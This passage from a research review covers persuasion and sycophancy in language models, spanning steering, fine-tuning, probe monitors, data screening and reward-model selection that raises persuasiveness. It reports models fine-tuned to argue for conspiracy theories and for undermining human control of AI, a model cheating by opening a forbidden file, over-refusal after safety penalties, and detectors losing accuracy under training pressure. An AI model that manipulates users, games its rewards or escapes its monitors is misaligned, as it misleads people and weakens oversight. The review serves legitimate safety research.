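The concept of persuasion is similarly distinct from the skill. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features found inside models, lists a feature in the early model GPT-2 labelled "terms related to persuasion and convincing arguments". Activating it makes the model more likely to write words such as "convincing", "persuasive" and "compelling". Someone reviewing a courtroom drama would use those words often without trying to change anyone's mind.

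*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) provides causal evidence about models as targets of persuasion. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly and added a passage arguing for a wrong answer. When a model switched to the wrong answer, a few attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another, accounted for most of the effect. These heads copied whichever option they attended to. A single direction controlled where they attended, and directly changing that direction changed the answer. The researchers found the same mechanism in four model families.

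Sun and colleagues provide a kind of evidence that is missing for speakers, but the direction they found may be a general mechanism for picking an answer, which persuasive text happens to influence. The direction selects among options A to D, and it also carried the effect when the "persuasive" text was only an instruction, added to a web page, to choose that page. It also doesn't follow that a model uses the same mechanism when it writes an argument for someone else.

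### Steering and fine-tuning a model that speaks

In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would try to persuade people without being instructed to. They adapted the APE test by removing the request to persuade. The simulated user begins by doubting a claim, and the score depends on whether the model's first reply argues for the claim. All their experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba.

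The researchers built a persuasion direction from 36 pairs of replies labelled in the original test as persuasion attempts and non-attempts. They also took directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination from an existing method for extracting "persona vectors". They then added each direction while the model wrote, first at individual layers and later at all layers at once.

None of the directions reliably increased unprompted persuasion. Steering with the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating directions changed the model's character as expected, but the rate of persuasion attempts rose slightly on some topics and fell slightly on others. The persuasion direction gave similar results, even though the researchers derived it from the same test they used to evaluate it. No steered model argued for the plainly criminal claims.

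Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The researchers took a set of short arguments about 56 fairly uncontroversial claims and removed the 280 deliberately deceptive arguments, leaving about 1,000. They trained one copy of the model on the remaining arguments and another on stereotypically villainous replies.

| Share of first replies that argued for the claim | Original model | Trained on benign arguments | Trained on "evil" replies |
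|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Plainly criminal acts | 0% | 4% | 82% |

The result of training on benign arguments is more worrying for ordinary developers, since a company might train a sales assistant or a health coach in a similar way. This training included no conspiracy theories, but it made the model more than twice as likely to argue for them. After the evil training, the model tried to persuade users of harmless facts only 6% of the time, down from 91%. Chang and colleagues suggest that it was trying to convince users of falsehoods instead.

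The failure of steering is weaker evidence against a persuasion feature than it may seem. Thirty-six pairs is a small sample, and the pairs may not have given a consistent direction. They also came from a test in which models are told to persuade, so many of the non-attempts were probably refusals. Subtracting refusals from attempts would give a direction for complying with a request. Adding that direction to a model that has received no request might well have no effect, even if the model has a separate persuasion feature.

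The success of fine-tuning doesn't settle the question either. Fine-tuning can change many parts of a model at once, so it could have strengthened one persuasion feature or altered several unrelated behaviors. The original model tended to give balanced answers, while the benign arguments all took a side, so training may only have taught the model to stop hedging. In one example, a user said that fresh juice tastes no better than bottled. The original model's reply described this as "a thoughtful perspective", while the fine-tuned model's reply described the taste of fresh juice as "simply unparalleled".

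*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) shows that training a model to persuade can have the side effect of making it easier to exploit. The researchers fine-tuned another small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 persuasive dialogues and then had it defend a sum of money against other AI agents that wanted a share. It gave away 83.5% of the money, compared with 12.4% before training. The model had played the persuader in every training dialogue, so it had seen almost no examples of anyone declining a request.

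*Emergent Persuasion* has other limits. It tested one small model and one set of benign arguments, and it used an AI judge. The test counts only arguments for the stated claim, so a model that argued forcefully against a conspiracy theory would score zero. Because the simulated user always begins by doubting the claim, it's also hard to tell whether a model has become more inclined to persuade or just more argumentative. The most important limit is that the test counts only attempts to persuade, and nobody measured whether the fine-tuned model's arguments would change a human reader's mind.

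### The nearest thing to a causal test

As of December 2026, researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which they turned a persuasion direction up or down inside a model and measured how much the model's replies changed people's beliefs. Several studies come close. Zeng and colleagues steered two models toward being charismatic, assertive and hyperbolic, and hyperbole responded most to steering in both. But they measured only how strongly the replies showed each trait, as rated by an AI judge. They also did not compare the results with steering in random directions, so part of the effect could have come from disturbing the model in any direction.

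The closest evidence comes from a bargaining experiment. In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) built directions for making counter-offers and for strategic politeness, and added them to Llama-3.1-8B's activations as it haggled over second-hand goods. The style of the buyer's messages changed clearly, with indirect requests rising from 24% to 37% and blunt phrasing falling from 30% to 19%. The effect on price was small. The average improvement rose from 0.40% to 0.52%, a difference of about 12 cents on a $100 item.

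This result fits the worry that a direction may change how persuasive a reply sounds much more than what the reply achieves. But it can't confirm that worry, because the other party was also an AI, which may not respond to courtesy as a human seller would. The directions also targeted politeness and counter-offers, which are only a small part of negotiating well.

### What sycophancy suggests

Researchers have studied the internal features of sycophancy more thoroughly than those of persuasion, and their results give some idea of what to expect. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found separate directions in the models they tested for agreeing with users who are wrong, flattering users, and agreeing with users who are right. They could turn each behaviour up or down without affecting the others, so sycophancy was at least two traits in those models.

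In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) asked whether reducing sycophancy requires a direction built for that purpose. They built one in the usual way, from about 2,000 labelled questions, and compared it with ready-made directions for playing a sceptic, a judge or a devil's advocate, none of which came from data about sycophancy. They tested the directions on philosophical questions in which the user had already stated an opinion, and measured how strongly the model favoured the matching answer.

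On average, the three role directions achieved 68% of the effect of the purpose-built sycophancy direction in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. They were not just copies of the sycophancy direction, because they were nearly perpendicular to it. Their cosine similarity with it, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was always below 0.17 in absolute value.

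Kelkar and colleagues stop short of concluding that sycophancy isn't a single direction. Two perpendicular pushes can feed into the same computation later in the model, so the angle between them doesn't prove that they work through separate mechanisms. Some of the effect in Qwen may not have been specific to any direction, since random pushes of the same size also reduced sycophancy on average, by about 40% as much as the roles did. It is safer to conclude that no single direction has exclusive control over sycophancy. A researcher who finds one that works may not have found the only one, or the one the model normally uses.

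Persuasion is a broader category than sycophancy, so it is probably no simpler inside a model. This is only an argument by analogy, though, and is little help in estimating how many features there might be.

### One feature or many skills

There is a better case for a single feature that represents trying to persuade than for one that represents succeeding. When someone asks a model to be persuasive, its behaviour changes in a consistent way. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) compared everyday replies with replies to an explicit request and found that models already rely heavily on information without being asked to persuade. On request, they used even more of it and largely stopped encouraging users to reflect for themselves. If one instruction can change a whole reply like this, something inside the model must maintain the instruction's effect from sentence to sentence, and that could be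 a direction.

*Emergent Persuasion* also suggests a shared component, because the effect of training on 56 benign claims spread to conspiracy theories. We would expect little spread if models learned to argue separately for each topic. But the shared component might be a willingness to take sides, which a model could have without being good at changing minds.

The best evidence that a single factor drives successful persuasion comes from the experiments with expert persuaders, where the number of factual claims accounted for most of the variation in belief shift. A direction that made a model state more facts might well make it more persuasive in that setting. But the same direction would presumably also be active when the model wrote an encyclopaedia entry, so it would be odd to call it a persuasion feature. A direction can also only bring out information the model has already learned.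 If a model has no information about a city's traffic, steering it to state more facts would probably make it invent some.

Changing attitudes and getting people to act seem to require different skills. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* tested eight strategies for getting people to sign a petition. Providing information about the issue changed attitudes the most but increased signing the least, though still by 16.2 percentage points. If persuasiveness were a single quantity, the strategies should rank in roughly the same order for both outcomes. However, all eight increased signing by fairly similar amounts, so they may have worked partly through something they shared, perhaps just a sustained conversation about the petition.

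Attempts to break persuasion into named tactics haven't worked much better. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) used AI models to label the tactics in conversations about donating to charity. Knowing which tactics a persuader had used gave almost no help in predicting who would donate. Appeals to guilt were associated with fewer donations: 56% of listeners donated when the persuader never used guilt, but only 16% did when it first appeared late in the conversation. This may not mean that guilt backfires, because persuaders may turn to it after a listener has refused.

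The wording of a message is no more dependable as a guide. *Persuasion Index* (2026) scores texts on features drawn from theories of persuasion, and finds that the language that tends to persuade varies with the dataset, the topic and the side of the argument. Rhetorical questions and direct address did not reliably distinguish the more persuasive arguments.

Persuasion also depends on timing. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) found that a model trained to persuade opened about 80% of conversations with questions about the listener's concerns, then moved on to concrete plans and requests for commitment. Steering is poorly suited to producing this sequence because it usually adds the same vector to the model's activations at every token. A constant push toward asking questions would help in the first turn but get in the way by the fifth. A single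 feature could still represent the goal of persuading, while the rest of the model determines what that goal requires at each stage.

Modelling the listener would then be one of the abilities this goal draws on. The probes in *How Do LLMs Persuade?* suggest that even a small model represents how a listener is reacting, but not that it uses this information when it is speaking. Confidence is probably easier to isolate, since assertiveness is a matter of style and styles tend to respond well to steering. It is also the ability least likely to be enough alone, because a model can sound certain without saying anything useful.

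Most plausibly, one direction or a handful of directions inside the model control whether it tries to persuade, while its success depends on separate abilities that it also uses for teaching, planning and conversation. This is a guess, because the experiments that would test it don't exist yet. It would be wrong if researchers found a direction in conversations about politics that also raised donations and petition signatures, even when they held the number of facts constant. If the effect disappeared when they held that number constant, they would have found a feature for being informative.

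## Monitoring and suppressing a measured trait

Developers can use an imperfect measure of persuasion without knowing whether persuasion is one feature or many. They could use a direction or probe to flag a model's replies, screen training data, steer the model during use, or change what it learns in training. Researchers have tried all four, but mostly on sycophancy, hallucination (making up information) and "evil" (a malicious persona).

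Much of this work builds on the method in *Persona vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). Their software needs only a short description of a trait to find a direction for it, which they call a persona vector. Adding the sycophancy vector made a model flatter its users, and adding the hallucination vector made it invent facts. The team also tested politeness, apathy, humour and optimism, but not persuasion. The method found no usable direction for some of the 53 traits that Zeng and colleagues examined, although they could borrow one from a related version of the same model.

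### Flagging replies

A monitor scores each reply and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The company can then block the reply, warn the user or keep a record. Probes suit monitoring because they take little compute to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) develops them for catching misuse of Google's models, and cites earlier work in which probes detected deceptive intent, often sooner and more efficiently than classifiers that read the text. Persuasion has had less attention. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* suggests that probes could find manipulation in large collections of conversations, but its own probes targeted successful persuasion, which may be honest.

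A probe might also detect when a model's statement conflicts with its activations. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on logic problems and rewarded one answer without checking whether it was correct. Under some versions of the reward, the model learned to give that answer even when it was wrong, but a probe fitted before the training could still read the correct answer from the activations. If this worked for claims about vaccines or investments, it would expose manipulation through false statements, but not manipulation that uses true statements to frighten or shame people.

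Even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose a model writes 100,000 replies, of which 100 are manipulative. A detector catches 95% of the manipulative replies and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- manipulative replies flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- other replies flagged: 0.01 × 99,900 = 999
- share of flags that are correct: 95 / (95 + 999) = 95 / 1,094, or about 9%

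A company that blocked every flagged reply would block more than ten acceptable replies for each manipulative one. The number of flags would also be a poor way to compare models. If a new model wrote 200 manipulative replies instead of 100, flags would rise only from 1,094 to 1,188, about 9%.

A second, more careful check can help remove false flags. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) combines probes that need little compute with methods that need more to detect high-stakes conversations. In the invented example, the second check would run on only the 1,094 flagged replies instead of all 100,000. If it confirmed 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, about 86 manipulative replies and 50 acceptable ones would remain flagged, so 63% of the flags would be correct. The gain would be smaller if both detectors made the same mistakes, such as treating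 any warm reply as manipulative.

Of the four uses, only flagging has been tested directly on people's beliefs. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, such as nudging someone who asked about money toward risky decisions. About half of the people used an ordinary chat window. The others saw a notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative, along with tags on replies that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking a reply highlighted the relevant phrase and named the hidden goal it might serve. People who saw these warnings moved 78% less toward the chatbot's goal. They also rated its advice as more biased and the chatbot as less ethical and reliable.

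However, the researchers produced the tags by having the chatbot choose a tactic before writing each reply, not by running a detector. They had also tried using a language model to classify replies from the text alone. On 100 replies, two human annotators agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The language model's kappa with the humans was between 0.01 and 0.11. The 78% therefore shows what warnings could achieve if a working detector existed.

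Text may not be enough partly because manipulation can depend on what the speaker knows. *CogManip* (2026) sets out rules for judging 15 manipulation strategies, and several of these rules require comparing a model's private reasoning with its reply. For example, a model counts as fabricating if it gives the user specific false figures when its reasoning contains no solid evidence. A developer can often read the reasoning of its own model, but an outside monitor may see only the reply.

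It's also unclear how much the accuracy of the tags mattered. No group in the experiment saw only a general warning, and none saw tags on the wrong replies, so inaccurate tags might have reduced belief shift just as much. If so, tags could also make honest advice less persuasive, and a detector like the one in the invented example would flag honest advice ten times as often as manipulation. *Just the Facts* gives some reason for optimism, because telling people that an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the AI's case against conspiracy theories. Perhaps warnings weaken arguments that depend on a hidden motive more than arguments that depend on evidence, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

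### Screening training data

Developers can also use a direction before training to predict how a dataset will change a model. *Persona vectors* does this by comparing the replies in the dataset with the model's own replies to the same prompts. Suppose the model's replies score 4 on average along the sycophancy direction, and the dataset's replies score 6. The difference of 2 suggests that training on the dataset will make the model more sycophantic.

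This difference predicted how strongly models showed each trait after fine-tuning across datasets, including some with no obvious connection to the trait. For instance, training on wrong answers to maths problems made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. The method also worked on individual examples from a collection of a million real conversations. Models trained on the examples with the largest differences showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones, even after a language model had removed examples that displayed the trait openly.

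But screening failed on a more realistic case of sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, a model whose training data is public. One stage of its training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, making the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked the model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected with lines such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before this stage of training and 32% of the time afterwards.

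Almost nothing in the training data looked like the cause. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and users corrected a fact in just 11 of those, usually for good reason. When one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise and the other didn't, the endorsing reply was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

The cause was the choice of models that wrote the replies. In about half the data, a large model wrote all the preferred replies and a much smaller one wrote all the rejected replies, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on this half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers kept the same text but swapped the labels, so that the small model's replies became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

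Blank and colleagues then used a direction to score every pair and removed the worst 60,000, but this did not reduce sycophancy. In earlier work, the same technique had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63% after filtering only 30,000 pairs. Here the signal was spread across so many pairs that a model trained on a random sample of less than a third of the data became just as sycophantic. The researchers suggest choosing preferred and rejected replies from models that are about equally sycophantic.

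These screening results all concern traits other than persuasion. Persuasion could pose a similar problem, though nobody appears to have tested this. A developer who trains a student model on preferred replies from a very persuasive model might make the student more persuasive, even if each reply looked neutral. Belief-shift experiments on the models that write the data could then be more informative than any score for individual examples.

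An experiment by Chang and colleagues gives more direct evidence that a screen for harmful content would be inadequate. Benign arguments made a model more willing to argue for conspiracy theories, even though the team had already removed every deliberately deceptive argument. To prevent this, a filter would have had to catch ordinary one-sided arguments, which are common in essays, reviews and advertisements.

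### Steering during use

If a model has already picked up an unwanted trait, the developer can subtract the trait's direction from the model's activations as it generates text. *Persona vectors* tried this on models that had become evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination during fine-tuning. Subtraction reversed the changes, but it also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects.

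A later experiment shows the side effects of suppression more clearly. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught a small model 1,000 facts about events that happened after its original training. Its accuracy on questions about them rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also hallucinated more, perhaps because stating an unfamiliar fact and making one up are similar tasks for a model. Subtracting the hallucination direction brought hallucination back to its original level but reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37%, so the model lost more than half of what it had just learned.

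Steering is also hard to calibrate. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that stronger steering can make replies less coherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites evidence that a vector that works on some inputs may have no effect, or the opposite effect, on others. In earlier research on two Llama 2 models, adding the sycophancy direction and subtracting it both reduced sycophancy.

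Researchers have mostly tried to add persuasiveness through steering, and even then Chang and colleagues' persuasion direction did not reliably change how often a model tried to persuade. Chebrolu and colleagues also added negotiating behaviour instead of removing it. No one has yet tested whether subtracting a persuasion direction makes a model less able to change people's beliefs. If persuasiveness in conversation comes largely from supplying facts, the fall from 93% to 37% is worrying, because a developer might reduce persuasion only by making the model worse at recalling facts.

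### Changing training

#### Preventative steering

As an alternative, *Persona vectors* proposes adding the sycophancy direction to a model's activations during fine-tuning to stop the model from becoming sycophantic. The developer stops adding it when training ends. The researchers compare this counterintuitive method to a vaccine.

To see why it might work, suppose that matching a set of flattering training replies requires activations 4 units further along the sycophancy direction than the model would normally produce. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the model produces those 4 units itself. If the developer adds the 4 units during training instead, the weights should change little in that direction. If the developer adds 6 units, the model overshoots, and training changes the weights to shift its activations 2 units the other way. When the developer stops adding units, the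 model should be no more sycophantic than it was at the start, and possibly less.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the overshooting version in *Shifting the Gradient*. When they trained a model on evil replies, adding the evil direction reversed the pressure that would otherwise have increased the trait. Adding it also reduced evil in models that had already learned it. Although the evil direction could protect against sycophancy, neither the sycophancy direction nor a random vector protected as well against evil. A developer who wants to prevent persuasion would therefore need a direction known to affect it, and none is available yet.

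Preventative steering did much less damage than subtraction. In the experiment with new facts, it brought hallucination down to its original level while accuracy on the facts stayed at 79%. On harmless medical data, it reduced sycophancy and hallucination to about zero and barely changed the MMLU score.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026), an independent audit from November 2026, reported less encouraging results. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data that raised their sycophancy or hallucination scores to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest preventative steering they tried, sycophancy still reached 28% in a Llama model, and 60% and 76% in two Qwen models. Hallucination stayed at 70% or above in all three. One possible reason for the weaker results is that Tang and colleagues steered a single layer, while Chen and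 Arditi steered all layers in their follow-up.

The models kept their general ability in the audit, with MMLU scores varying by at most about 2 percentage points as the steering got stronger. But steering against one trait also changed how willing the models were to refuse dangerous requests. Steering against hallucination made all three models comply with far fewer such requests on one standard test. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and their direction varied between tests. In Llama, compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one test and fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the small differences may be noise, but the results show why a stable MMLU score is not enough to call the method safe.

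#### Subtracting a trait score from the reward

A developer can also build the measure into the reward. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, made an early attempt. They trained a probe to detect sycophancy inside a reward model, then defined a new reward:

new reward = original reward − λ × sycophancy score

The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. To test the new reward, Papadatos and Freedman had a language model comment on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and kept the highest-scoring of up to 32 comments. Choosing from more comments made the feedback more sycophantic under the original reward and less sycophantic under the new one. They only selected among finished comments, so the experiment did not show how training a model on the penalty would affect it.

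Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, generalise this idea for training. They are mostly researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. Their version scores the trait at every token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step:

new reward = task reward − λ × (s₁ + γs₂ + γ²s₃ + …)

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the trait's scores at the first, second and third tokens, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later tokens less weight. Suppose a three-token reply earns a task reward of 1 and has trait scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sum is 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.081 = 0.731. With λ = 0.5, the new reward is 1 − 0.366 = 0.634. A reply that did the task equally well without showing the trait would keep the full reward of 1, so training would favour it.

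Similar penalties greatly reduced cheating and harmful answers. In one experiment, a model had to solve number puzzles without opening a file that contained the target number. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts in which it opened the file from about 15% to 100%. With a penalty based on an internal score, cheating nearly disappeared and the model solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. In another experiment, a penalty cut a measure of harmful answers from about 0.7 to 0.01 in two models, but the models then refused 14–20% of safe requests. With much longer training, their answers degenerated into repeated refusals or long moralising passages, which also received low harmfulness scores.

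#### Penalising reliance on sycophancy

Sycophancy was harder to remove. Fel and colleagues took up the OLMo 3 problem, aiming for a model that learned everything useful from the preference data without becoming more sycophantic. A language model judge classified fewer than 1% of the replies as sycophantic, with a higher rate among rejected replies than chosen ones. Removing 30,000 pairs using their own sycophancy direction reduced sycophancy only slightly. The tokens that scored highest on this direction looked much like the top tokens on random directions.

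Penalising individual answers failed too, probably for the same reason. A penalty on sycophantic replies has little effect if hardly any replies are sycophantic. Both methods reduced sycophancy only to the extent that they stopped the model from learning, so the developer could have got much the same result by lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model.

The approach that worked penalised what the model used to tell the preferred reply from the rejected one. During preference training, a model increases the gap between the probabilities it gives to the two replies. Fel and colleagues measured how much this gap depended on the sycophancy direction, by multiplying two quantities:

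reliance = (how far the activations lie along the direction) × (how much the gap changes per unit of movement along it)

They squared the result, averaged it over examples, multiplied by λ and added it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Suppose the activations lie 2 units along the direction and the gap changes by 0.3 per unit. Reliance is then 0.6, and with λ = 0.5 the penalty is 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18. If the model learns to tell the replies apart in other ways and the gap changes by only 0.1 per unit, the penalty drops to 0.02. The model can still represent sycophancy, but the loss increases when its preference depends on that representation.

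With this penalty, sycophancy stayed close to its level before preference training, and average performance on six benchmarks was close to that of the normally trained model. This held for OLMo models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, using similar values of λ. Preventative steering did moderately well in the same comparison. Several other ways of measuring reliance did not work, so a developer would have to get the details right again for another trait.

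Sycophancy could also still be detected after training. The researchers scored each detector by how often it ranked a sycophantic example above a non-sycophantic one. The original direction's score fell from 98.1% to 93.1%, while a newly fitted probe separated the two kinds of example perfectly throughout. Training against a detector can weaken it, so developers should judge success by the model's behaviour as well as by the score they trained on.

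This is the best evidence so far that a developer can suppress a socially harmful trait without losing the rest of what training teaches, but it covers only one kind of sycophancy, abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. This behavior is easy to target because the right answer is known and almost nobody wants a model to abandon it. Persuasion has no comparable right answer, and some people want models to be persuasive.

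### What suppression would take away

A penalty on belief shift would weaken the smoking adviser from the first section. It would also make a model worse at getting patients to finish a course of antibiotics and at showing worried parents why a rumour about vaccines is false. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) lists charitable giving and wellness programmes among the purposes for which models already use persuasion.

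False alarms would add to the damage. If a company used the detector from the invented example as a penalty in training, it would punish 999 acceptable replies for every 95 manipulative ones. These mistakes would do more harm than random ones because they are more likely to fall on replies that resemble manipulation, such as an emotional appeal to a smoker with young children or a blunt warning about a fraudulent investment. Training would then teach the model to avoid firm advice where people most need it. The over-refusal that Fel and colleagues saw with harmful requests suggests that the model might, for example, answer every medical question by recommending a doctor.

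Manipulation is therefore a better target for suppression than persuasion. Honest methods can also change minds, so a model could stay persuasive without manipulation. In simulated criminal trials, Wei and colleagues found that appeals to logic and several dishonest tactics were associated with larger shifts in an AI juror's belief, and they had some success with penalizing the dishonest tactics. Fel and colleagues were able to suppress sycophancy without making the model worse at other tasks, which is also encouraging. But nobody has shown that manipulation can be separated from honest persuasion inside a model as easily as sycophancy can be separated from other abilities.

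The first difficulty is defining the trait. *CogManip* includes a strategy called "doubling down", in which the model plans not to compromise and refuses to acknowledge the limits of its position after a user points out an error or directly challenges its view. This definition could also cover a model that correctly insists the earth is round. Blank and colleagues count giving way in that case as sycophancy, so a developer who penalised doubling down without checking who was right could make the model more sycophantic. Similarly, the definition of "authority faking", in which a model borrows outside endorsement to put its position beyond challenge, might cover a model that cites a medical association's guidelines.

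Even with better rules, annotators would have to apply them consistently, and the two in the DISARM study agreed only moderately. A probe trained on labels like theirs would learn some of their inconsistency. Developers may do better to start with narrow forms of manipulation that are easier to verify, such as invented statistics or a concealed commission, and leave flattery and emotional pressure until they have better labels.

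Whatever the target, finding out what suppression has removed requires testing the model on people before and after, with true and false claims scored separately. Suppose a model originally moves listeners 10 points toward true claims and 9 points toward false ones. An intervention that changed these figures to 9 and 2 would be a clear improvement. One that changed them to 3 and 2 would make the model much worse at correcting people's mistakes, but a test that used only false claims would give both interventions the same score.

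## Training a model to score higher on persuasion

Researchers have used persuasion measures to make models more persuasive, and two of the teams tested the results on people. Hackenburg and colleagues used predictions of belief change to choose a model's replies in political conversations with adults in the UK. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained a model on persuasive text and measured how much its arguments changed the views of readers in the US. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* rewarded a model for every turn that shifted its listener's beliefs, but all the listeners were other AI models.

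### Choosing replies with a reward model

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. They report 76,977 participants, but many took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different people. After conversations of two to ten turns, they measured how far participants' beliefs had shifted on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group.

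The first experiment also supplied the data for a reward model. The researchers cut each of 56,283 conversations from the experiment into fragments: the first turn, the first two turns, and so on. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict from each fragment how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also trained it to predict the participant's next message, whether the participant would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how the participant would rate the conversation. These extra tasks made the model less likely to overfit the training data.

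In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. The reward model predicted how much each would shift the participant's view, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring reply. For example, if someone objected that a road charge would hurt poorer drivers, one candidate might describe exemptions used in other cities, while another might sympathise and change the subject.

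This procedure is selection rather than training, because it never changes the persuading model's weights. It therefore works even on commercial models that outsiders cannot fine-tune. The table compares its measured effect on people with those of the other methods in the study.

| Change | Compared with | Gain in belief shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies, open Llama models | No reward model (7.3 points) | 2.32 |
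| Reward model chooses replies, developers' own models | No reward model (9.8 points) | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open Llama models | No such fine-tuning | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | Basic instruction to persuade (8.3 points) | 2.29 |
| Ten times the training compute | The smaller model | 1.59 |
| Personal information about the listener | No personal information (8.5 points) | 0.43 |

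Selection increased the open models' persuasive effect by about a third. The effect of the smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from roughly 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. The study's headline figure for training methods is a gain of up to 51%, but the average gain from selection was only about 6% for the developers' own models.

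Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models gained less because their candidate replies were too alike. Choosing the best reply helps less when the replies differ less. Suppose the effects of a model's possible replies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the reward model ranks them perfectly. The best of 12 replies will then be about 1.6 points better than the average reply. If the standard deviation is only 0.3 points, the advantage falls to about 0.5. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the advantage grows slowly as candidates are added, reaching about 1.9 points for the best of 20 and 2.5 for the best of 100. A real reward model also makes mistakes, and the more candidates it has to choose from, the more likely it is to pick one it has overrated.

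The researchers think their result understates what a reward model could do, because every candidate at a given turn followed the same instructions. For instance, if the instructions were to tell stories, the reward model could only select among stories, even when a listener seemed to want statistics.

Fine-tuning on successful conversations worked less well than using the reward model. The team chose about 9,000 conversations in which the participant's view had moved further than their background, the issue and their initial opinion would predict. Models trained to imitate these conversations were not detectably more persuasive. One likely reason is that a conversation can succeed because the listener was unusually open that day, and a model that imitates it learns to copy everything in it, including the parts that made no difference. The reward model had the advantage of also learning from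 failed conversations.

Personalisation also had a small effect, even when the reward model had participants' age, education, party and reasons for their initial view. This is reassuring about short political chats with strangers, but it is weaker evidence about an assistant someone has used for a year, since no participant had that kind of relationship with the AI.

Larger models were more persuasive, but developers' changes to training had a bigger effect. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one, although the two were about the same size. That is more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute. They could not see what OpenAI had changed, and their data contain no evidence that it was aiming for persuasion.

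#### How much of the gain came from facts

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the gain to information. Across their eight sets of instructions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more belief shift, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested. Instructions to provide evidence worked better than instructions to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or draw out the listener's views before arguing. The last two did worse than a simple instruction to be persuasive.

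However, the extra claims don't seem to explain most of the reward model's effect. In the open models, selection added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the 2.32-point gain. This estimate is rough because the 0.3 comes from comparing instructions, and the claims that the reward model favoured may have been better than average. But it suggests that the reward model also selected for something else, perhaps the relevance of a claim to what the listener had just said. A developer who limited the number of facts might therefore undo only part of this kind of optimisation.

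It is also unclear whether the added persuasion lasts. A month after talking to GPT-4o in the first experiment, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect. The team ran this follow-up before building the reward model, so it did not measure how long changes in people's views last when the reward model selects the replies.

### What happened to accuracy

The reward model predicted belief change and had no information about whether a claim was true. To measure the effect on accuracy, the researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each one from 0 to 100. They counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers. All of those messages came from a single model, so the automated checker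 may have been less reliable on messages from the other models.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. Selection by the reward model lowered that share by 2.2 percentage points in the open models. Imitating successful conversations raised it by 4.9 points but did not make the models more persuasive.

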